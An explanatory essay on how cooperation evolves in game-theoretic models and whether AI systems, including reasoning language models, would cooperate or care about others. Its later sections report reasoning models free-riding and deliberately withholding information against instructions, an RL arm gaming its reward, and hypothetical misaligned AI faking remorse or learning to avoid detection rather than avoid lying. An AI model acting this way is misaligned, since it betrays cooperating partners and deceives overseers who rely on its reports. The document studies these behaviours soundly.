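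If Bob lets Alice look, she can cooperate until she finds a 20 in the envelope and then betray him. She earns 15.3 on average and Bob loses 5.8, so he would be better off never having met her. If he instead leaves as soon as she opens an envelope, she can earn at most 3.8 on average by betraying him, whether or not she looks first, because she gets only one chance and the envelope probably contains a 2. She does better by never looking and always cooperating, which earns her 10 even though she gives up a gain of 20 every tenth round.

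If Alice looks and cooperates anyway, cooperation is stable only if the relationship is worth at least as much to her as the *largest* temptation. If she doesn't look, it only has to be worth as much as the *average* temptation. In the example, the relationship is worth 10, the largest temptation is 20 and the average is 3.8, so cooperation is stable only if she doesn't look.

Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, starting from thousands of random mixtures. Many populations came to cooperate without looking, while others ended up with constant defection, which is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs. The model also predicts that Bob has no reason to mind calculation if the temptations are always small compared with the value of the relationship, or if a betrayal would do him little harm.

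Critics of Frank's theory object that a person could evolve to be in love today and cheat tomorrow. Hoffman and colleagues' answer assumes only that people can't weigh up the costs while appearing not to, which is a weaker assumption than a lasting emotion. Some evidence supports it. Deliberating slows people's responses and widens their pupils, and participants in one experiment thought more highly of people who returned a lost wallet without hesitating. Hoffman and colleagues admit that love hasn't been shown to work this way. Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, argue that people who don't look at the costs are more attractive partners even for a single interaction, because large temptations won't sway them.

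Caring about a partner is one way to keep agents from looking at what they would give up by helping, since it draws their attention to what the partner needs. A firm habit or a taboo against even considering betrayal would work just as well. The model therefore explains why calculating can be a disadvantage, but not why selection would favour caring over a habit or taboo.

### Mistaking a relationship for a single meeting

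In laboratory games, people often give money to anonymous strangers whom they will never knowingly meet again. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, trace this to the unequal consequences of two mistakes. Someone who takes a single meeting for the start of a relationship wastes one favour, but the opposite mistake may lose them years of exchange.

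Suppose Alice thinks there is only a 16 percent chance that her meeting with Bob will be the first of a series, and that a series lasts ten rounds on average. Bob plays tit for tat, and b and c are 3 and 1 as before. If she defects, she earns 3 points whether or not they meet again. If she cooperates, she earns 2 from a single meeting and an average of 20 from a series. Compared with defecting, cooperating earns her 1 point less in 84 cases out of 100 and an average of 17 more in the other 16, for an average gain of about 1.9 points. Cooperating is worthwhile as long as the chance of a series is above 1/18, or about 5.6 percent.

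Delton and colleagues let this choice evolve in populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. Agents received an unreliable cue about whether they would meet a partner once or repeatedly, and then either played tit for tat or always defected. In one set of simulations, agents formed the most accurate beliefs they could, and selection acted on how often they cooperated when they believed they would meet a partner only once. At first they almost never cooperated in these meetings. With the same payoffs and a 16 percent chance that this belief was wrong, they evolved to cooperate 87 percent of the time when a series averaged five rounds and 96 percent when it averaged ten.

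In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, and selection changed how much evidence they needed before treating a meeting as the start of a series. They evolved to need very little evidence. When a series lasted ten rounds, they cooperated in about 60 percent of single meetings and defected in only 1 percent of series. Selection can therefore produce the same generosity through a motive to be kind without expecting a return or through a reluctance to believe that any meeting is the last. It is hard to tell from people's behaviour which of these they have.

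The result depends heavily on the strategies the agents could use. In the original simulations, an agent that defected first could never make up for it, so an early mistake was disastrous. Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, repeated the simulations with a repentant strategy that defects in the first round and cooperates from then on. Against tit for tat, this strategy earns 3 in the first round, loses 1 in the second if there is one, and then receives the normal gains from cooperation. In the example it averages 18.3 over a series, only 1.7 less than the 20 that tit for tat earns. Cooperating at the start is then worthwhile only if the chance of a series is above 37 percent, so a 16 percent chance is no longer enough.

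Zefferman also examined agents that had no cue about how long their relationship would last. Cooperating in the first round was stable in about 85 percent of 250 combinations of payoffs and probabilities when the alternative was constant defection, and in 64 percent when the alternative was the repentant strategy. When Zefferman added a forgiving strategy and a shrewder repentant one, cooperating in the first round was never stable.

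In their *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), who had raised a similar objection, Delton and colleagues accept that such strategies weaken the effect but maintain that selection still pushes in the same direction. In the example above, however, it pushes the other way. Delton and Krasnow (2014) have a better answer to Zefferman's most hostile case. In *An independent replication*, they point out that the best first move there is to defect even in a relationship that is certain to last, so an agent loses nothing by mistaking such a relationship for a single meeting. They use their model, which assumes that starting out cooperatively is beneficial in long relationships, only to study what uncertainty adds to that.

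This assumption may be too optimistic. According to *Super-additive cooperation*, when people can choose how much to help, not just whether to help, neither repeated interaction nor competition between groups is enough by itself to reliably support cooperation in one-off encounters.

Even where the result holds, it does not show that kindness beats calculation. A selfish agent could do the same sum that favoured cooperation at 16 percent, and Zimmermann and Efferson find that the behaviour that evolves in this model is what an unbiased, rational agent would choose. Only an agent that treats "probably a single meeting" as "certainly a single meeting" goes wrong. Better information therefore reduces the generosity. When Delton and colleagues made the cue clearer, so that agents who believed a meeting was a single one were wrong only 7 percent of the time, cooperation with ten-round series fell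 from 96 to 47 percent. In this model, an agent that always knew which meetings were final would have no reason to be generous in them.

### Guilt in populations of simulated agents

In the trust game, guilt prevents betrayal. It can also repair a relationship after an accidental defection, which could otherwise set off a long run of retaliation between reciprocators. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, modelled agents that stop cooperating for good once a partner defects, unless the partner apologises. Guilt-prone agents apologise after an accident and go back to cooperating, while fakers apologise and then defect again.

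An apology that requires a sacrifice can separate guilt-prone agents from fakers. In the model, a round of mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points, mutual defection earns 1, and exploiting a cooperator earns 3. Suppose the players expect another 20 rounds. If there are no further accidents, an accepted apology earns a guilt-prone agent 1 extra point per round, or 20 in total. A faker gains only 2 points, in the next round, and then has to apologise again. If apologising means giving up more than 2 points but less than 20, it is worthwhile for the guilt-prone agent but not for the faker. If the partner sees through half of all fake apologies, a sacrifice of just over 1 point is enough to deter faking. Rosenstock and O'Connor accordingly find that guilt evolves most readily when relationships are long, apologies require a low or moderate sacrifice, and guilt is hard to fake.

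*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) models guilt as a deduction that agents make from their own payoff after defecting, which leads some of them to start cooperating. Agents with non-social guilt make this deduction regardless of what their partner does, so an unrepentant defector can go on exploiting them. Agents with social guilt make it only if their partner also does so after defecting, but keeping track of the partner's feelings also lowers their payoff.

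In an earlier model where everyone could meet everyone, guilt had to be social to succeed. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that on networks, where agents meet only their neighbours, both social and non-social guilt could survive because guilt-prone agents formed clusters that shielded them from exploiters. Guilt also remained dominant at higher penalties than it did when everyone could meet everyone. Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?* reports that in the published version, which had 900 agents, a strategy with social guilt took over in many settings. The simulations tested whether guilt spreads once some agents have it, but not how it first arises.

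The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock, who was not involved in that study, told Science News that simulations rest on many assumptions and that nobody should draw strong conclusions from a single one. She values this one for showing where guilt can and cannot last. Her main doubt about applying it to AI is that today's chatbots can apologise without losing anything. Unless people can see its inner workings, a badly aligned system could fake remorse and then offend again. In her own model with O'Connor, the worst case is one in which apologising carries no penalty and partners believe every fake apology, so a faker gains 2 points each time.

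"Guilt" in these models is also just a rule that deducts points and changes behaviour. A real feeling of guilt would spread for the same reason if it caused the same behaviour, but so would any other mechanism that caused that behaviour.

### Motives that others can read

Guilt in the trust game, cooperating without looking and costly apology all benefit an agent by leading others to trust it. This works only if others can tell which motive the agent has, and if faking the motive either fails often or loses more than it gains. The motive must also be hard to change. If Bob could switch off his guilt after Alice had given him her point, he would earn 3 instead of 2, and she would have no more reason to trust his guilt than to trust a promise.

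People only partly meet these conditions. Blushing and hesitation are difficult to control, which makes some feelings hard to hide or imitate. But Rosenstock and O'Connor note that guilt has no characteristic facial expression or posture. People also sometimes fall for false remorse. Feelings can fade when circumstances change, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people who become unexpectedly successful may fall out of love with their partners.

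Selection can favour *Homo moralis* even when people cannot read each other's motives, as long as people with the same motive keep meeting. The generosity that comes from uncertainty does not require readable motives either, but people must be unsure whether they will meet again. An artificial agent could differ from people on each of these points. For instance, its partners might be able to read its source code, but its motives could also be much easier to rewrite than a person's.

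## How the ability to calculate changes cooperation

Refusing to look at a temptation helps only when the partner can see the refusal. Often nobody can tell how hard a person thought before acting, and thinking takes time and attention. In 2016 Adam Bear and David Rand asked what selection favours under these conditions. Their paper, *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, started a line of models about whether better reasoning makes agents more or less cooperative.

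### Habit and deliberation

*Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) restates and extends the original model. With probability p, two agents play a repeated game, or one with some other future consequence such as a damaged reputation. Otherwise they play a one-off donation game. An agent can act on a habit, which is the same in both kinds of game, or it can deliberate, which subtracts an amount from its payoff but reveals which kind of game it is in. The amount varies from one decision to the next, since people are sometimes busy or hurried, and every value between 0 and d is equally likely. The agent deliberates only when the amount is at most T.

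In the repeated game, two cooperators earn b − c each, as before. If only one player cooperates, both get nothing, because the cooperator soon stops helping and the defector gains little from a long relationship.

Suppose everyone except Alice cooperates by habit and, after deliberating, defects in one-off games only. If Alice doesn't deliberate, a habit of cooperating earns her b − c in repeated games and loses her c in one-off games. Compared with a habit of defecting, she gains

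p(b − c) − (1 − p)c = pb − c

so cooperating is the better habit if p is greater than c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, more than a third of games must be repeated. Tit for tat and reputation have the same threshold, with w or q in place of p.

Deliberating changes nothing for Alice in repeated games, where she would cooperate anyway, but it saves her c in one-off games. It is therefore worth

T = c(1 − p)

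to her on average, and she deliberates whenever the price is lower than that. Bear and colleagues call this strategy the dual-process cooperator.

"Always defect, never deliberate" is stable at every value of p. Among these defectors, a cooperator earns nothing in repeated games and loses c in one-off games, so Alice has no reason to find out which game she is in. When the dual-process cooperator is also stable, selection tends to favour whichever strategy does better in an evenly mixed population. With b = 3, c = 1 and d = 1, that is the dual-process cooperator when p is above about 0.41.

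### What happens as deliberation becomes free

Dual-process cooperators deliberate in a share T/d of their decisions, so they do it more often as d falls. If half of all games are repeated, T is 0.5, and the model gives these results:

| Highest price of deliberation (d) | Decisions with deliberation | Cooperation in one-off games | Cooperation in repeated games | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
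| 10 | 5% | 95% | 100% | 1.94 |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 100% | 1.69 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.75 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |

Once d, the payoff an agent gives up to deliberate, falls to c(1 − p), agents deliberate every time and never cooperate in one-off games. This leaves them worse off, because they no longer receive each other's help in those games. Even when d is zero, they earn only about half of what they earned when d was high. But no agent can gain by returning to habit on its own, because the others would still defect against it.

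Cooperation in repeated games survives however much effort deliberation takes, but when it takes none, all the cooperation that remains is instrumental. Making deliberation easier can even help this kind of cooperation to start. Suppose only a tenth of games are repeated, too few for a cooperative habit to be stable, and d is 0.05. For agents that always deliberate, deliberation lowers their payoff by 0.025 on average, but they gain 0.2 when they meet each other. They do better than defectors once they make up more than an eighth of the population.

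This assumes that deliberation always gives the right answer. Bear and colleagues also consider deliberation that sometimes fails, so that an agent can mistake a repeated game for a one-off game and lose b − c. Suppose nine games in ten are repeated and deliberation is right nine times in ten. Deliberating then saves an average of 0.09 in one-off games and loses 0.18 in repeated ones, so the agent should cooperate without thinking, even if deliberating takes no effort. As in Delton and colleagues' model of generosity, mistaking a repeated relationship for a one-off encounter is the more harmful error. But cooperating without thinking is better only while the agent's judgement is poor enough. In the example, effortless deliberation becomes worthwhile once it is right about 95 percent of the time, and a perfectly accurate agent would defect in every one-off game.

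### When deliberation makes agents more cooperative

In the original model, selection never favours agents that defect by habit and cooperate after deliberating. Stephan Jagau and Matthijs van Veelen show in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) that this result depends on the assumption that all possible amounts of payoff an agent gives up to deliberate are equally likely.

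For example, let b be 3, c be 1 and p be 0.3, just below the threshold for a cooperative habit. Alice and Bob both defect by habit, so deliberating helps Alice only if the game is repeated and Bob has deliberated too. Deliberating gains her 0.6 on average if Bob always deliberates, and 0.3 if he does so half the time. Suppose the effort of deliberating, measured in the same units as the payoffs, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Alice then deliberates only 60 percent as often as Bob does, which gives him less reason to deliberate, and eventually neither of them does. Now suppose the effort is nearly always between 0.2 and 0.4. If Bob always deliberates, Alice's gain of 0.6 exceeds the effort, so she deliberates too, and they cooperate in nearly all their repeated games.

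In this second population, all cooperation results from deliberation. An earlier summary of the work, in the Tinbergen Institute's *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam* (2016), reports that bell-shaped distributions of prices can have this effect. It also describes equilibria in which players never deliberate and instead wait to see whether the game continues.

Deliberation can also correct a prejudice. Bear and colleagues consider people who rely on rough cues, cooperating by habit when a partner seems likely to return and defecting otherwise. Someone with this habit may assume they will never again meet a person with a foreign accent, and so defect. If they stop to think, they may realise that the person is a new neighbour and cooperate. Deliberation can therefore raise or lower cooperation, depending on the habit it overrides. However, it doesn't make an agent in any of these well-mixed populations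 cooperate in a game that really is one-off.

The result can differ when agents keep meeting others like themselves. In *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, Mosleh and Rand (2018) placed 100 simulated agents on networks, with b = 4 and c = 1. When agents had fewer neighbours, habitual cooperation took over at lower values of p, and agents gave up less of their payoff to deliberate. When they had fewer than b/c neighbours, cooperation did best at every value of p. The pattern was nearly the same on four kinds of network.

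Hamilton's rule helps to explain this. If a fraction r of an agent's partners share its strategy, beyond those who share it by chance, a strategy that defects after deliberating will often meet itself. In a one-off game, defecting saves c but loses rb on average, so deliberation is worth only (1 − p)(c − rb). With b = 3, c = 1 and p = 0.5, this is 0.5 among strangers, 0.31 among cousins and negative among siblings. Close copies of one AI system might resemble siblings in this respect, if their decisions do vary together.

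The same results appear in *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (2023), where each agent repeats whatever has earned it the most in the past instead of reproducing or copying its neighbours. Defection without thought still does best when repeated games are rare, as does dual-process cooperation when they are common.

### Do people cooperate less when they think?

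All these models assume that an agent wants only its own payoff once it deliberates, so they leave out people who help because they care about others. Experiments on time pressure help test this assumption, because hurrying people should make them more generous if they are cooperative by habit and selfish on reflection.

In a 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak, groups of four played a public goods game, in which the players' contributions to a common pot are doubled and shared equally. A player gets back only half a cent for each cent they contribute, so they always earn the most by giving nothing. People who had to decide within 10 seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least 10 seconds before deciding.

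Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014), in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, failed to reproduce the effect in five experiments, although they made their procedure more and more like the original. Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, tested a much larger number of people, with a time limit of 10 seconds in their first study and 5 seconds in their second. The table gives average contributions as a share of the maximum, with four of Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester's comparisons:

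| Experiment | People | Under time pressure | After a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, 1 | 68 | 52% | 43% |
| Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, 2a | 95 | 58% | 58% |
| Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, 2b | 88 | 57% | 62% |
| Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, 2c | 96 | 62% | 56% |
| Isler and colleagues, 1 | 1,384 | 63% | 64% |
| Isler and colleagues, 2 | 1,597 | 62% | 65% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what the theory predicts. It came entirely from a version of the game in which the money starts in the common pot and players decide how much to take out. In that version, the averages under time pressure and after a delay differed by 0.19 standard deviations, a small effect. In the usual version, where players decide how much to put in, average contributions were the same. But one result from that version gives the theory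 some support: 0.8 percent of hurried players contributed nothing, compared with 4.8 percent of those who had to wait.

Rand's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants. According to Bear and colleagues, it found that deliberation reduced cooperation in games where defecting always earns more and had no effect where cooperating could be profitable, as the theory predicts. But *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* (Costa, Arantes and Keating, 2022) describes a later analysis in which the effect came mainly from studies that told people to rely on their emotions, an instruction that may do more than stop people from thinking. Rand replied that an effect remained in one-off games after those studies were excluded.

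A large replication by several laboratories also cast doubt on the effect, but Mosleh and Rand point out that 66 percent of the people under time pressure missed the deadline. Excluding these people doesn't solve the problem, because those who answer quickly may be more generous to begin with. Mosleh and Rand cite a later experiment that avoided the problem and found more cooperation under time pressure.

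Other ways of limiting thought give equally mixed results. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* supports the theory. But *Rethinking spontaneous giving* finds that extreme time pressure makes people more selfish, and *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* reports less cooperation when a second task distracts people. Experience with these games may explain some of the disagreement. Rand and colleagues found that the effect faded over the years among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. By 2013 the typical worker had played about ten such games.

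The evidence therefore suggests that the effect is small at best and changes direction with the set-up. The amount people gave after they had time to think is more informative. In Isler and colleagues' second study, people who had to wait took 28 seconds on average and still contributed 65 percent. Across both studies, those who correctly worked out that giving nothing would earn them the most contributed 61 percent, whereas in Bear and Rand's model they would have contributed nothing.

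Isler and colleagues attribute this mainly to strong reciprocity, a willingness to sacrifice for others who are expected to do the same. The result shows that people can see that defecting would earn them more and still cooperate, though the amounts of money were too small to show what they would do under a large temptation. A calculating agent's behavior depends on its goals as well as on how well it calculates.

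### An agent that works out what others want

Reasoning can also help an agent to choose its partners. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator. Theory of mind is the ability to explain behaviour by what others want and believe. The agent uses its partner's actions to estimate which motives the partner has, and then chooses whatever maximises

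own payoff + B × partner's payoff

where B, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the partner has this same kind of motive. In the donation game it cooperates if Bb is greater than c, so B must exceed c/b, or one third in the example. It starts with a B of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among the other types it might meet.

Suppose the other types are selfish agents, which always keep their money, and altruists, which always give, and that one action in twenty is an accident. If Alice keeps her money in the first round, Bob's B falls from 0.5 to 0.09 and he stops cooperating. If both give in the first round and Alice then keeps her money in the second, his B is still 0.5, so he treats her lapse as an accident and continues to cooperate. The Bayesian Reciprocator forgives more readily as it gets to know its partner, unlike generous tit for tat, which forgives at a fixed rate.

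It also takes account of what Alice believed. If Bob has just refused to help her, her refusal to help him may be fair retaliation, so it counts less against her than it would under image scoring.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in evolving populations where every decision had different payoffs and sometimes a different number of players. Tit for tat can't play such games because it has no way to identify which action counts as cooperating. In populations of ten that also contained selfish and altruistic agents, the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type when pairs met at least three times. When pairs met nine times, it remained the most common until nearly 30 percent of actions were accidents. It also succeeded when agents met only once but could watch each other's interactions.

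In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator competed against strategies including tit for tat, generous tit for tat, "win-stay, lose-shift" and an extortionate one. It was the most common type in nearly all the conditions tested. Cooperation among the simpler strategies broke down once more than a tenth of actions were accidents, while the Bayesian Reciprocator coped with two to three times as many accidents.

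Cooperation is more fragile when agents see different things. Each agent assumes that everyone who watched an event saw the same thing it did. Selfish agents took over when 7.5 percent of observations were wrong.

The model assumes that the agent cares about others. Its formula gives weight to the partner's payoff from the start, and the agent uses reasoning only to decide who receives that concern. An equally clever agent that gave the partner's payoff no weight (B fixed at zero) would use the same inferences to find people to exploit. The simulations show that selection can favour conditional concern combined with good judgement, but not that good judgement leads to concern.

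The selfish agents in these simulations are also easy to beat, because they consider only the current game and so reveal their selfishness at once. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that no agent can fake the behaviour of a Bayesian Reciprocator without adopting it. But a selfish agent that plans ahead could adopt it for a while. If it knows that it will play the donation game nine times, it can cooperate eight times and then defect. It would earn 19, while two Bayesian Reciprocators playing each other would earn 18 each. The simulations include no such agent, although it is the kind that people worried about advanced AI have in mind.

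### Language models that reason

Developers train reasoning models, a type of language model, to work through a problem at length before answering. In 2025, Li and Shirado found that these models cooperated less than other language models in economic games, a result they called "calculated greed".

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had sets of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, agents chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members couldn't. Each agent also received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally within the group, so if all seven agents were in the same group, a contributor got back only 0.23 tokens for each token contributed. The prompts gave the agents the rules but no goal.

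The researchers ran the tests between January and March 2025 on models such as GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning models. Much stronger systems have since replaced these models. "Free riders" are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution | Free riders | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
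| GPT-4o | no | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | yes | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | yes | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | yes | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | yes | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | yes | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

People in the experiment that the researchers based this game on contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They mostly used punishment to enforce contributions, whereas the language models used rewards more often than punishment.

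Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. But the models also differ in size, training data and much else, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The three versions of o3-mini differ only in how much they reason, so comparing them is a better test, and they contributed more when they reasoned more. The evidence for that trend is thin, because the researchers could afford only one run of o3-mini at high effort. They could also afford only one run of o1-preview.

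In the public goods game, an agent can save tokens by defecting. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that incentive in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten agents running the same model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. An agent could ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks. Sending was free, and the sender kept a copy. The instructions told every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others.

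A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted completed 204 tasks. The eight language models, all in use in 2025, completed 6 to 79 percent as many. Their results barely correlated (0.16) with their general ability, as measured by users' ratings.

To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system sent all the requests, an agent mainly had to answer them, which tests whether it shares. When the system answered all the requests, an agent had to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks, which tests whether it can do the work. The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages of the 204 tasks:

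| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when it didn't have to share and very badly when sharing was its main job. Gemini-2.5-Pro, another highly capable model, shared almost everything. GPT-4.1-mini was poor at the work itself. Yadav and colleagues also read 8,807 of the private notes that agents wrote before acting, and concluded that the weak results came largely from deliberate withholding rather than confusion. They accept that such notes may be rationalisations of a decision rather than its cause.

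The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered 95 percent of requests in the normal game, but completed far fewer tasks when the system sent the requests automatically. An agent that was only unwilling to share would have ignored requests in both conditions. Something about the automated requests, perhaps their number, may have changed its behaviour, so its 17 percent does not measure only unwillingness. There is stronger evidence that o3 was unwilling to share, because it did badly in both conditions and answered only 60 percent of requests in the normal game.

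### Why reasoning models might cooperate less

The dual-process models suggest that better calculation is the explanation. A language model trained on human writing may pick up people's cooperative habits, and reasoning may then override those habits when defecting would give a higher payoff. Some of the agents' stated reasons fit this explanation. In the public goods game, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff because its group had no way to punish it. Appeals to the game's Nash equilibrium, in which nobody contributes, were 32 percentage points more common in groups whose contributions collapsed than in groups whose contributions grew.

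But that game lasted 15 rounds and let agents join a group with rewards and punishments, so an agent that calculated well had reasons to cooperate. The o1-mini agents earned about 40 tokens a round, no more than they would have earned if nobody had contributed, while full cooperation would have earned them 52. Their play looks more like a textbook answer to the one-off game than skilled calculation. Calculation also can't explain why o3 withheld information that was free to send. A perfectly selfish agent would have no preference between sending it and withholding it, and one that followed its instructions would send everything.

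The framing of the game may matter too. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' prompts called the task a "public goods game" and explained the payoffs, as an economics exercise would. A model trained on many such exercises may give the standard solution even if it would behave differently in an ordinary job. To check this, the researchers retold the game as a story and varied its numbers, and the difference between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini largely remained. Yadav and colleagues hid how many tasks the other agents had completed, in case the ranking made the work seem like a contest. This helped some models and hurt others that used the information to coordinate. In Isler and colleagues' experiments, describing the same game as giving instead of taking raised people's contributions by four to seven percentage points, while time limits changed them by at most three. Framing could easily affect language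 models that much, but the gap between o1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B is 67 percentage points.

Training that rewards individual scores could explain why models withhold information even when they lose nothing by sharing it. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers to problems that the model solves alone. A model trained this way may learn to pursue whatever score its own work receives and neglect everything else, including an instruction to help the group. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, a small bonus of 10 percent for senders made the models that had withheld information much more cooperative, which fits this explanation. However, a bonus also draws attention to sharing, which could be why it worked.

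Neither Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues nor Yadav and colleagues varied how a model was trained. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same reasoning problems, reward one copy for its own results and the other for its team's, and then have both play the same games. If calculation itself undermines cooperation, both copies should defect more than the original model in games where a player gains by defecting. If the cause is rewarding a model for its own results, only the first copy should defect more.

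## Whether training would make an advanced AI care about others

The Bayesian Reciprocator cares about its partners because its designers wrote the partner's payoff into its formula. Developers of a language model instead adjust billions of numbers until the model's behaviour scores well, and any motives it has result from that process. A model might come to care about people by imitating them, or because understanding another mind leads to sympathy with it. Designers might also try to build concern in, or raise AI agents together in the hope that they become sociable.

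### Imitating people

Byrnes thinks imitation is why today's language models are mostly not ruthless, and he expects it to have less influence on more capable systems. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that an AI could never run a company for years or found a new science by acting at random, so some process must find the actions that work. He knows of only two such processes, imitation and consequentialist search.

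In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers train the model to predict the next word of text that people wrote. The model then writes by outputting the words it predicts, so it imitates people. A model that copies what people do also copies their reluctance to lie and steal.

Consequentialist search, by contrast, picks whatever actions make its goal most probable. If the goal is that somebody be happy, the result might be a plan to drug them. Penalizing lies leads an agent to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid lying, because only detected lies are penalized. Byrnes points to the years before language models, when researchers mostly built agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for good results. These agents often exploited loopholes. In a case Google DeepMind described in 2020, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block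 on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its underside without stacking it.

Copying people is an imperfect safeguard. As one reader of the essay objected, people who are not sociopaths can still be ruthless when they hold power and expect to get away with it, and a faithful copy would be too. A model that can predict every kind of writer can also predict swindlers, so later training has to determine which kind of person it acts like.

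Byrnes mainly worries that advanced AI will have nobody to imitate. Since 30,000 BC, people have created science and industry with the same brains and no textbooks from outside. An AI that could do the same would be worth a lot of money, so he expects developers to keep trying until they build one. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. They would need more than notes to each other to develop new sciences. If a series of people who had never seen linear algebra each got one hour to develop it and pass on their notes, none of them would have time to understand the subject well enough to add to it, however good the notes were.

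The models in the box would therefore have to keep changing their weights, the numbers that store what they know, and something would have to decide which new ideas to keep. Errors would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right, but if they kept what worked, success at some objective would shape them over the centuries, and the human writing they started from would matter less and less. Byrnes doubts that language models can do this at all and expects superintelligence to come from a design more like the brain. The argument doesn't depend on that forecast, because anyone who got language models to do this would have added the same kind of search.

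Readers of the essay raised two good replies. The first is that human inventors also search for what works, and most of them aren't ruthless, because their social instincts affect what they want. A model that begins by imitating people may begin with human-like goals, and reinforcement learning might then make it better at pursuing them. The second is that developers can continue "character training", which teaches a model how it ought to behave, for as long as the model learns anything else. The model would also interpret new experience in light of its existing values, as people do. The reader who proposed this thought it more than 50 percent likely to produce "nice AIs", but was somewhat less confident about superintelligence.

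Whether values get diluted depends on the relative strength of learning from results and character training. Suppose each round of learning from results replaces 1 percent of a model's original character. After 100 rounds 37 percent of it is left, and after 500 rounds less than 1 percent. If each round also includes character training that restores 1 percent of whatever is missing, the original character never falls below half. Dilution is therefore avoidable in principle, but this calculation assumes that character training restores the character itself. If it works by rewarding behaviour that looks good to a judge, the model may learn to look good to the judge, which is Byrnes's point about lying.

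### Modelling others with one's own circuits

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks that understanding others may itself lead to caring about them. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he proposed building AI that cares about all sentient life, meaning every being that can feel. He argued that this may be easier than building AI that cares only about humans, because the AI will be sentient too. He suspects that people feel some empathy even for animals because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, since that is the most efficient way to do it.

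*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* makes a similar case. People constantly simulate one another in order to get along, and doing what we expect someone to want often feels good in itself, even with a stranger. An AI also has to simulate people to follow their instructions well. If simulating people also makes an AI want to satisfy them, AI systems should become more caring as they become more capable.

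Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, had already considered this route in his essay *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). He finds it plausible that people understand others by reusing the machinery for understanding themselves. Imagining somebody else's pain can then hurt, because the brain represents it in the same format as its own. But an AI may have nothing that corresponds to human emotions, and the functions that pain has in us may be split among several separate parts of it. Its model of a suffering human would then have little in common with its model of itself, and predicting the suffering would not disturb it. Soares offers this as one example of how a mind with a different structure can respond differently to the same training, and he doesn't conclude that AIs will certainly lack empathy.

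Language models may fit Sutskever's picture better than the AI that Soares has in mind does. They learn to represent people before developers train them to play an assistant, and they may reuse those representations for the assistant. This is a guess about how the models work internally, although some researchers have tried to increase the overlap between a model's representations of itself and of others.

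Even with complete overlap, understanding others would not be the same as caring about them, since a bully taunts someone because he knows it hurts.

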